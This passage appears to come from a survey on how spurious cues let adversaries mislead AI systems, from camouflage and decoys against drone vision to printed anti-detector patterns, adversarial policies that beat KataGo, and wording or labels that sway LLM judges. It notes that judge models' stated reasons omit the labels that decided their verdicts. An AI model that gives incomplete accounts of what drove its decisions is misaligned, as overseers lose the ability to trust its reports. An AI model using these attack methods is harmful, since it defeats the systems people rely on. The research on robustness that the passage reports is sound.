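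Strike records alone could not show whether the paint works. Suppose that drones hit 50% of the plain trucks they attack and 40% of the striped ones. An analyst would need records of about 390 attacks on each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, the paint is mainly meant to keep the search from flagging a truck at all, and trucks that are never flagged don't appear in strike records. To measure that effect, the analyst would also need to know how many trucks of each kind used the road.

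Dazzle paint's use in the First World War is a poor guide to whether it works against drones. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed. Khomenko reports in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that target-recognition software doesn't depend on those estimates. A drone's detector checks whether a truck is in the picture, and a pattern that hides the truck's heading may not change the result.

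### Three mechanisms

An adversary can mislead a vision model by removing a feature the model relies on. The driver who parks in a field removes the road from the image, and an army that paints over the green and the Z removes features of the truck itself. Removal works only if the remaining evidence is too weak to identify the object. In the linear example, the truck's own features had a fifth of the total weight, too little to make up for the missing road.

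The adversary can also add a feature that points to another class. The truck keeps everything that identifies it, but the picture now contains stronger evidence for something else. Suppose a classifier gives "truck" a score of 3 and "bus" a score of 1, and converts these to probabilities in proportion to e³ and e¹. The truck gets 88%. If the adversary adds something that raises the bus score to 4, the truck's probability falls to 27%, although its own score has not changed. A detector that judges each class separately would still report a truck, so adding a feature is most useful against a model that has to choose a single label.

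The remaining mechanism is to present the object in a way the training data doesn't cover. Training corrects a model's answers only on the examples in the data. Far from those examples, the answer depends on how the model extrapolates. An adversary can use this mechanism without knowing any of the model's cues, but can't be sure of the result, since the model may extrapolate correctly. For example, it may still recognize a truck painted with stripes by its shape.

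Painting a truck in zebra stripes removes the green cue and also makes the truck unlike anything in the training images. An experimenter could separate these effects by photographing the same truck in stripes and in an ordinary civilian colour, which would only remove the green. If the truck escaped detection equally often in both, the stripes would add nothing beyond removing the green.

### Tyres, painted outlines and decoys

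Russian ground crews began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft in about August 2023. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 at Engels-2 air base. The tyres were probably meant to confuse missiles or drones that compare the view from their camera with a stored picture of an aircraft. They obscure the smooth surface and clean outline of the wings, so the view matches the picture less well. They could also mislead a trained detector by making the aircraft look unlike those in its training data. The tyres cost almost nothing, but crews have to remove them before the aircraft flies.

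Newdick writes that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed this purpose. In September 2024, she described putting tyres on a plane's wings and said that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark is better evidence than any available on the zebra paint, because she was describing how models behave. However, she gave no error rate and didn't say that any missile had missed a bomber.

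According to RFE/RL, Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. Here the adversary adds a cue, the silhouette, using only paint. RFE/RL does not mention any missile hitting a painted outline.

Radar systems can be misled in the same way. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that Russia has launched alongside armed Shahed drones since 2024. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes a small object look larger. The resulting signature is close enough to a Shahed's for the defender to treat the decoy as a threat. The signature is a spurious cue because the lens can produce it without the warhead that makes a drone dangerous.

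Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. If the defender can't tell the two kinds apart, and every interceptor hits and costs $500,000, destroying one armed drone costs $1 million on average, because the defender also fires at one decoy. Firing is still worthwhile if an armed drone would do more than $1 million of damage, so a decoy can work even when the defender thinks there is an even chance that it is harmless. Cheaper interceptors reduce the benefit to the attacker. With Ukraine's $2,500 Sting drone, the same calculation gives $5,000 per armed drone.

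The record supports the claim that decoys can use up interceptors, but it doesn't show that they fool automated classifiers, since a human radar operator could make the same mistake. Maurin, who founded the decoy developer Fog Defence, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a false signature to work mainly when it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake.

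### Words in the scene

Written words are among the easiest features to add. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI photographed a Granny Smith apple and ran the photo through CLIP, the same kind of model that MultiMon searched. CLIP gave the correct label a probability of 85.6%. When they stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

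CLIP learned from internet images and their captions, where the writing on an object often names it. That makes the writing a useful cue in training, but someone can change it without changing the object. CLIP also had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and adding a misleading feature works best when a model is limited in this way. A model that answers in full sentences can describe both the apple and its misleading label, but this one example doesn't show how often newer models do so.

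Written words are not always spurious cues. The writing on a road sign affects what a self-driving vehicle should do, so someone who puts up a false sign is forging evidence that the system is right to use. The Z on a Russian truck is closer to the label on the apple, because the truck would belong to the same army without it.

### Printed patterns on clothes and cars

Some people who want to avoid surveillance cameras use a computer to search for a pattern that confuses a detector, and then print it. The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after police installed object-recognition cameras at Kottbusser Tor, an underground station in Berlin. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Weckert ran a random pattern through YOLO, a widely used family of open-source detectors, and recorded its confidence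 that a person was present. He then rotated, flipped or recoloured parts of the pattern, step by step, to lower that confidence. When Koebler held the finished shirt in front of himself, the box marked "person" disappeared from the screen, and it returned when he moved the shirt away.

The test used Weckert's own camera and the kind of model he had used to design the pattern. The police won't say which software they run, so he doesn't claim that the shirt works at the station. Koebler doesn't describe a trial with an ordinary shirt, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering the wearer's body.

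Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, built a program that generates patterns and improves them by testing them on detectors. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he had run about 31 million tests and said his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. In August 2026, he and the video makers Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and tested it by driving past a camera from Flock, which sells licence-plate readers. Swearingen said they "proved it was effective."

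The later account of the filmed test is much less favourable. Carscoops (2026) reports that the camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It also reports that, according to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save a picture if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the wrapped car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. In the terms of the previous section, the open-source detectors were surrogates, and the weakness did not transfer reliably to the target.

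A pattern that fools a detector in most still pictures can also fail on the road, because the camera captures many frames of a moving car. Suppose the wrap fools the detector in 90% of frames, the camera takes 20 frames as the car passes, and one confident detection is enough to save a picture. If the frames were independent, the driver would escape only 12% of the time. Successive frames are similar, so his chances would be better than that.

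Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the effect more carefully in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They computed decals for the tops of vehicles, using only colours that a printer could produce, and placed them in simulated aerial images. They compared each decal with an ordinary one of the same size. The computed decals made four object detectors miss between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles, but the ordinary decals accounted for between half and nine tenths of that effect. One detector missed 5.3% of vehicles with the computed decal and 4.9% with the ordinary one. Without this comparison, researchers can credit a computed pattern with an effect that almost any sticker would have had.

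The decals did better against some segmentation models, which label each pixel as vehicle or background. Against one model that the researchers had used to compute the decals, the success rate from nearly overhead fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. The camera can no longer resolve much of the pattern at the greater heights, so an aircraft can avoid most of the effect by flying higher.

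Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights, but 21 pairs are too few to show that it fails outside the simulation. If its true success rate were 12.1%, as in the matching simulation, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no success in 21 attempts. At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above 13.3%. One decal did succeed at closer range, where the simulation also gave the best results.

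*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in a physical test, in which researchers projected images of camouflaged vehicles onto 3D-printed scenes and photographed them. The paper calls its usual accuracy measure unreliable for this test because there were so few images, and a projected pattern doesn't have to survive printing or weather. The test shows that such a pattern can still work when photographed with a real camera, but it gives little evidence of how often a painted car would escape detection.

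### Why a computed pattern is only partly a spurious cue

The green and pink blobs on the shirt are probably not a spurious cue, since few people in the training photographs would have worn anything like them. Weckert found the pattern by querying a model, so in this respect the shirt is more like computed pixel noise than like a truck in a field.

Part of the effect can still come from spurious cues. Weckert told Dezeen, in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, that detectors never learned what a human is, only "what humans statistically look like in millions of training images". Clothing is part of that look, but it doesn't determine whether someone is a person. A detector that relies on the usual look of a clothed torso therefore relies on a spurious cue, and a pattern that covers the torso removes that cue.

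In the decal experiments, the printable decal fooled the segmentation model 12.7% of the time, and a plain grey square of the same size did so 8.2% of the time. Covering part of the vehicle was therefore enough for much of the effect. The printable decal also removed 11.1% of the vehicle's visible pixels underneath it and only 1.9% elsewhere. But an ordinary decal with a design almost never fooled this model, so what covers the vehicle matters too. The grey square may have done better than the ordinary decal because it looks more like a road surface, but the study didn't test this.

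A computed pattern can be much more effective when it has to fool a model in only one picture. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated pictures, with no limits on its colours. On average, these patterns made the model lose 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single printable decal for all vehicles and views made it lose 3.0% on the same pictures. The large effect depends on details of the model and the picture that a driver can't control. A decal that has to work on every vehicle and from every height mainly hides the part of the vehicle beneath it.

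When the researchers replaced an idealised set of colours with the ones their printer could produce, the decal's success rate rose by 12 points on one segmentation model and fell by 12 on another. A strong spurious cue in shared training data should affect most models in the same way, as the bird feeder did. These differences suggest that a computed pattern depends partly on the peculiarities of each model, which can change when a developer releases a new version, even if the training photographs stay the same. Weckert plans to release a new shirt pattern with every new version of YOLO.

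## Using position and behaviour to mislead an automated opponent

When an automated system has to respond to a person moving around it or playing against it, that person can mislead it by where he stands and what he does, as well as by using paint, tyres or printed patterns to change how an object looks. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives driving and trading as examples. A pedestrian can't add noise to a self-driving car's camera images, but he can step off the kerb. A trader can't alter other people's orders on an exchange, but he can place his own, which appear in the market data that a rival's trading program reads.

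A *policy* is the rule an agent, such as a robot or a game program, uses to choose its actions from what it observes. An *adversarial policy* is one trained to make a particular opponent, the victim, do badly.

### Why a fixed opponent is easier to beat

When both players are learning, each has to keep adjusting to the other. An adversary avoids this difficulty if the victim has stopped learning, as most deployed models have. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

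Suppose the game is in state s. The adversary takes action a, the victim takes action v, and the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, v). If the victim's policy π is fixed, the probability of each v depends only on s, and averaging over the victim's actions gives

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σᵥ π(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v).

Only the adversary's action is left to choose, so the victim can be treated as part of the environment and the two-player game as a one-player learning problem. The adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. Black-box access to the victim is enough, because an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn by playing against it and observing the results, without knowing π.

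In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a program plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper will win 40% of rounds and lose 30%. A player who noticed this strategy could beat it every time with scissors, but the program doesn't adapt. It would have to play each move a third of the time to leave the opponent nothing to exploit. Developers often try to remove such weaknesses through self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself.

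### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps. They trained each adversary for about eight hours on four processor cores, covering 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

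In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker, trained through self-play, won 47% of episodes. An adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. This masked runner won 99% of the time against the same adversary. What the runner observed must therefore have caused its falls, rather than any physical obstruction by the adversary. Masking would be a poor defence, though, because the normal blocker won 78% of its games against the masked runner.

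The adversary had found particular movements that the runner handled badly. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat it. Gleave and colleagues tested one blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both were very different from the runner's training opponents, and both won less than 1% of games. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during normal games. Activity during games against the adversary was the least probable under this model, but activity against the random opponent was only slightly more probable. Monitoring for unusual internal activity would therefore have been an unreliable way to tell a dangerous opponent from a harmless one.

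The results in the other games were less clear. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also won without standing up, but random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, so the kicker's poor shooting or unfamiliarity with such opponents may explain much of the adversary's success. In sumo, a humanoid that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents.

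The adversary did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to it having fewer joint positions to vary, 15 instead of 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

Further training of the runner cut the original adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to about 10%. A runner trained only against this adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Another runner trained against both did better, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games. When the researchers repeated their search against the retrained runners, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These lay flat and tripped the runner, so the extra training may have protected it against confusion but not against physical obstruction.

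*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker that redesigns its own rewards as it learns and concentrates on the moments when a poor move would harm the victim most. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to bystanders that aren't competing with the victim. It also questions earlier attacks in which one member of a cooperating team worked against the others. Random actions by one member alone could greatly increase the team's failure rate, so a team's failure doesn't show that the attacker misled anyone.

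### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were worse than people at these games, which might explain why they were so easy to beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the same approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human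 players.

Researchers who attacked the Go program KataGo could run its network on any position but could not see its weights, which is more than black-box access. Training their first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary led KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules it had trained with. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program.

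The new adversary used what is now called the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first forms a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo misses many opportunities to save the ring. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

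This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, yet it lost to amateurs. KataGo's defence improved only slowly as it searched more. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. But once the program had found the attack, people could copy it with almost no computing. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

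Ordinary skill achieves far less against KataGo. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost his first game against it and won the next two. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. In the second game, he chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, then tried to protect his lead. Shin and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo with different settings, so the comparison between them is inexact. But Shin received two stones and Pelrine gave nine, a difference large enough to suggest that Pelrine did not win by playing better Go.

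The attack also works on other Go programs. With no further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs, and the adversary was planning its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. People can adapt more easily and have used the attack successfully against both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

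### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the resulting networks and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

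The table gives the adversary's win rate against each defence, first for an existing attack and then for one trained against the defended program.

| Defence | Existing adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic positions in training, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
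| Nine rounds of alternating training | a few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the new adversaries in the table used some form of the cyclic attack. They varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and these changes were enough to defeat the training, though a person would hardly notice them. After KataGo's developers added more positions to its training in 2024, another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Human experts could also carry out several of the new attacks.

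Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no gain, in a position where it then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so a group that the adversary had seemed to lose comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves forbidden by this rule. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

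The defences increased the computing needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that still won 42% at 65,536 visits took 26% as much computing to train. Training against a known attack takes relatively little computing, and finding new attacks to train against is the slow part for a defender. In the nine-round experiment, the adversary's side used 18 times as much computing as KataGo's.

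Ju and colleagues later had more success by changing the network design. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), they alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and nearly every defence in the table also seemed to work until someone trained a new adversary against it. KataGo itself now has transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often, but doing better in ordinary fights doesn't show that they can withstand a cyclic attack.

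### Spurious cue or gap in skill?

A Go program can lose because it relies on a spurious cue or because it is bad at some kinds of position. The best argument for a spurious cue comes from KataGo's developer, David Wu, in a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. Wu believes that Go networks evaluate a group by something like tracing it in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until they reach the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly.

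Suppose a ring has five liberties and the group surrounding it has seven. If each side starts filling the other's liberties, the ring will lose. A network that goes round the ring twice counts ten liberties and rates the ring as safe. The same procedure gives the right number for a group with ends.

The repeated count is then a spurious cue, since it predicts whether a group will survive but the actual liberties decide the outcome. According to Wu, the rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and where it fails the group often survives anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder rule. An adversary, however, can create the exception in almost every game.

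The gift attack may have a similar cause. The rule against repetition rarely affects which move is best, so a network can do very well in training while nearly ignoring it.

On the other reading, KataGo hasn't had enough practice with rings. A road exists in the world, and an adversary can separate it from a truck, but Wu's repeated count exists only in a calculation that the network may or may not perform. If every systematic mistake counts as reliance on a wrong feature, the term "spurious cue" explains very little. KataGo also improves with practice on rings and with more search, as one would expect if it lacked skill. If one bad counting rule caused all the losses, learning a better rule should have fixed every kind of ring, but KataGo learned to handle some rings and kept losing to others. A defender of Wu's explanation can reply that the network memorised exceptions and kept the old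 rule for everything else.

KataGo is confidently wrong about circular patterns, whereas a player who simply lacked practice with them might be expected to be unsure. Ju and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their ordinary convolutional network had a mean squared error of 2.58 on circular patterns, and the mixed network had 1.07. If their scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as is usual for such networks, calling every position even would give an error of 1, and always giving the losing side about an 80% chance would give 2.58. On that scale, the mixed network was no longer badly misled, but it still did no better than calling every position even. The positions came from games played by an adversary that had learned to produce such errors, so the results probably overstate how wrong the networks are about rings in general.

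Ju and colleagues had trained both networks on a million games between strong human players. Tseng and colleagues had found that a transformer was vulnerable too, and suspected that self-play was the cause. The newer result suggests that the vulnerability can arise without self-play. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, as Wu's explanation requires.

A direct test of whether the network counts a ring's liberties twice would keep the actual liberties the same, change only the total that a repeated count would give, and see whether the network's estimate changed. Wang and colleagues came closest by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. A few channels deep in the network responded very differently to the two positions, and training on cyclic positions had changed the same channels in a similar way. This shows that the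 network's response depends on whether the ring is complete, but it doesn't show double counting.

The evidence favours a spurious cue as the explanation for the cyclic attack, although Wu's account of the exact rule is still an informed guess, which he calls an oversimplification. The case is weaker for the robots. The blocker's position is useful information, since the runner lost more often without it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner may rely on features that help against a normal blocker but are easy to manipulate. For example, the angle of an upright blocker's leg might show where the blocker is about to step, but it means nothing when the blocker is lying on the floor. However, they didn't identify any such feature, and the runner may instead never have learned what to do about an opponent on the ground.

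## Wording, format and labels that sway language models

Someone who wants a particular answer from a language model can often get it by changing features of a text that shouldn't affect the answer. They can alter a document's layout, sentence patterns, length or place in a list, or attach a claimed author or date, without changing its content. A person can reword a page in a few minutes, and another language model can produce a thousand versions of it.

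Whether such a feature is a spurious cue depends on the task, as with the road in the truck example. Length matters when an operator has asked for a short answer, and a date matters when someone wants the current tax rate, but neither should determine which of two short stories is better written.

### Layout and the wording of instructions

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains some of the best-known measurements of how layout affects language models. Its prompts contained an instruction, one or more solved examples and a question. The researchers wrote rules for changing only the layout, such as putting a label like "Answer" in capitals, replacing the colon after it, changing the spacing or numbering the options differently.

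The researchers tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and compared the accuracy of the best and worst layouts. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, it reached 76 points on one task. Larger models, more examples and extra training in following instructions did not remove the effect. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

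Wording and format usually affect recent models much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt only asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and a method, and a third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either. On a separate test of only 77 questions, a small model with 8 billion parameters seemed to improve from 53% to 70% with the third prompt, but its three scores on the larger set were within two points of each other.

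Small models can still fail badly when the prompt's format changes. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B answered about 88% of 2,365 school science questions correctly under each of four instruction wordings when given no solved examples. Adding two solved examples to the prompt reduced its accuracy under one of those wordings to 36.6%, but presenting the same examples as earlier turns of a chat removed the drop. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that models become less sensitive to the prompt as they get larger and after they are trained to follow instructions.

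Newer models aren't always more robust, though. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested models as graders. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell from 99.6% in the base version of the task to 83.5% in a long version, while the older GPT-5.5's fell only from 100% to 98%.

Ku's results are also weaker evidence about adversaries than about ordinary users, because three sensible prompts only show how much accuracy varies when nobody is trying to cause an error. An adversary can try hundreds of prompts and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. Sclar and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 show how far the worst case can be from the typical one.

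But he has to find that worst case for each model. Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that helps one model often doesn't help another. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports the same for newer models, and adds that the best format for a single model can change with the length of the input. Some formats also appear best only by chance. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tested calculations about electricity networks, the format that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its lowest average error on 50 cases did worse than another format on 100 new ones. Layout is therefore more like computed pixel noise, which often works on one model and fails on another, than like the bird feeder, which misled many image classifiers.

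### Sentence patterns as a sign of the subject

A sentence pattern is more likely to be a cue from the training data. Geography questions often follow the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", which is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If most questions with that pattern in the training data ask for a country, the pattern alone predicts the kind of answer.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built training data in which this link was perfect. They took 17 kinds of fact from a collection based on Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a book belongs to, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. The sentences were deliberately vague, along the lines of "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that no single word revealed the subject. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of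 these examples.

The test used five versions of each sentence. One kept the training wording, one used synonyms and one used paraphrase, which preserves the meaning but changes the pattern. The other two kept the pattern but changed the meaning, one with antonyms and one with random words of the right grammatical type. The test also put each fact into a pattern for a different kind of fact, such as a place and its country into the pattern for genres. The table shows the share of correct completions for the model with 13 billion parameters, along with the paper's examples of the five versions.

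| Version | Illustration | Pattern of the same subject | Pattern of another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model had only memorised which names go together, because then the pattern would not have mattered. In the antonym row, the model completed the fact equally well even though the sentence no longer made sense. But it did need something like a sentence, since random words usually made it fail in this experiment. By contrast, Shaib and colleagues open their paper with a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

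The experiment's design makes the large drop less surprising. The sentences used deliberately vague terms such as "association", which could link a place to a country, a continent or a capital city. The sentence pattern was therefore the clearest sign of which fact the experimenters wanted. A model that relied on it was using the best information in its training data, much as a detector trained only on trucks on roads uses the road to identify a truck. The experiment shows that language models, even one with 13 billion parameters, can learn such a cue. It did not measure how strongly they rely on sentence patterns in ordinary text, where the words usually make clear which fact is meant.

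Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. One task was to classify tweets as positive or negative. With synonyms in the instruction, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on patterns that counted as familiar and 0.36 on the others, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44.

These gaps are weak evidence. The researchers didn't know which patterns the models had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. A model that responded inconsistently to wording would also do better on the "familiar" patterns, because they were selected for its correct answers. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o speculative, and they tested no reasoning models. They also report that reliance on sentence patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

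### Labels that change a verdict

Many organisations now use language models to judge other texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks, training other models and AI-assisted review among the uses. A judge may score one text, choose between two or rank several. Its verdict often decides who gets something, so people whose texts are judged have a reason to look for cues that sway it.

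Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges with made-up labels. The judges had to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and give a brief reason. After each pair, the researchers added a sentence about each text, for instance that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. They then swapped only the labels and asked again.

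*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer was labelled "2025" and the other "1950". With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 30 points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must therefore have changed, and more if some of them moved towards the older label.

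The later study also reports a cue acknowledgement rate, the share of the judges' reasons that mention the label. The rate was zero for GPT-4o when the label was a date. It was also zero for Claude 3 Haiku on the stories, where the date moved its verdicts by 71 points. Labelling one author as educated and the other as uneducated moved Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 65 points, and 1.5% of its reasons mentioned education. Gemma 3 27B favoured stories labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model by 45 points, and its reasons mentioned the source equally rarely.

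A model can often mention a label that barely affects its verdicts, and rarely mention one that strongly affects them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, although that label moved its verdicts by only 3 points. It mentioned education in 76% of its reasons for factual answers but in only 13% for stories, where education moved its verdicts by 74 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the six judges. With only 100 pairs, shifts of a few points may just reflect which pairs the researchers picked.

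An auditor who read hundreds of the judge's reasons would find no sign that the labels had decided so many verdicts. This omission doesn't necessarily make the judge dishonest, because a brief reason can't include everything, and writing "clearer and more complete" doesn't deny that the date mattered.

It is harder to say whether the labels are spurious. The date of a factual answer can be evidence of its quality, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date and a judge can't check every statement. For a short story, the date and the author's schooling are much harder to defend as evidence of quality. Yet the average shift was larger for stories (about 23 points) than for factual answers (about 18). The judges relied more on the labels where they were less relevant, perhaps because quality was hard to judge from the texts alone.

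The researchers also put the labels after both texts, in the part of the prompt where an operator would normally supply information, which gives the labels some credibility. An entrant can usually write only in their own text, and a degree mentioned in the story itself might sway the judge less or even count against the entrant. The shifts are therefore best read as the effect of a label that seems to come from a reliable source, such as one taken from an application form field that nobody checks.

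### Judges of late 2026

The six judges in that study were already old when it appeared. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from earlier years with five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer. Because these models write no text, judging with them costs about 1/37 as much as with a current language model.

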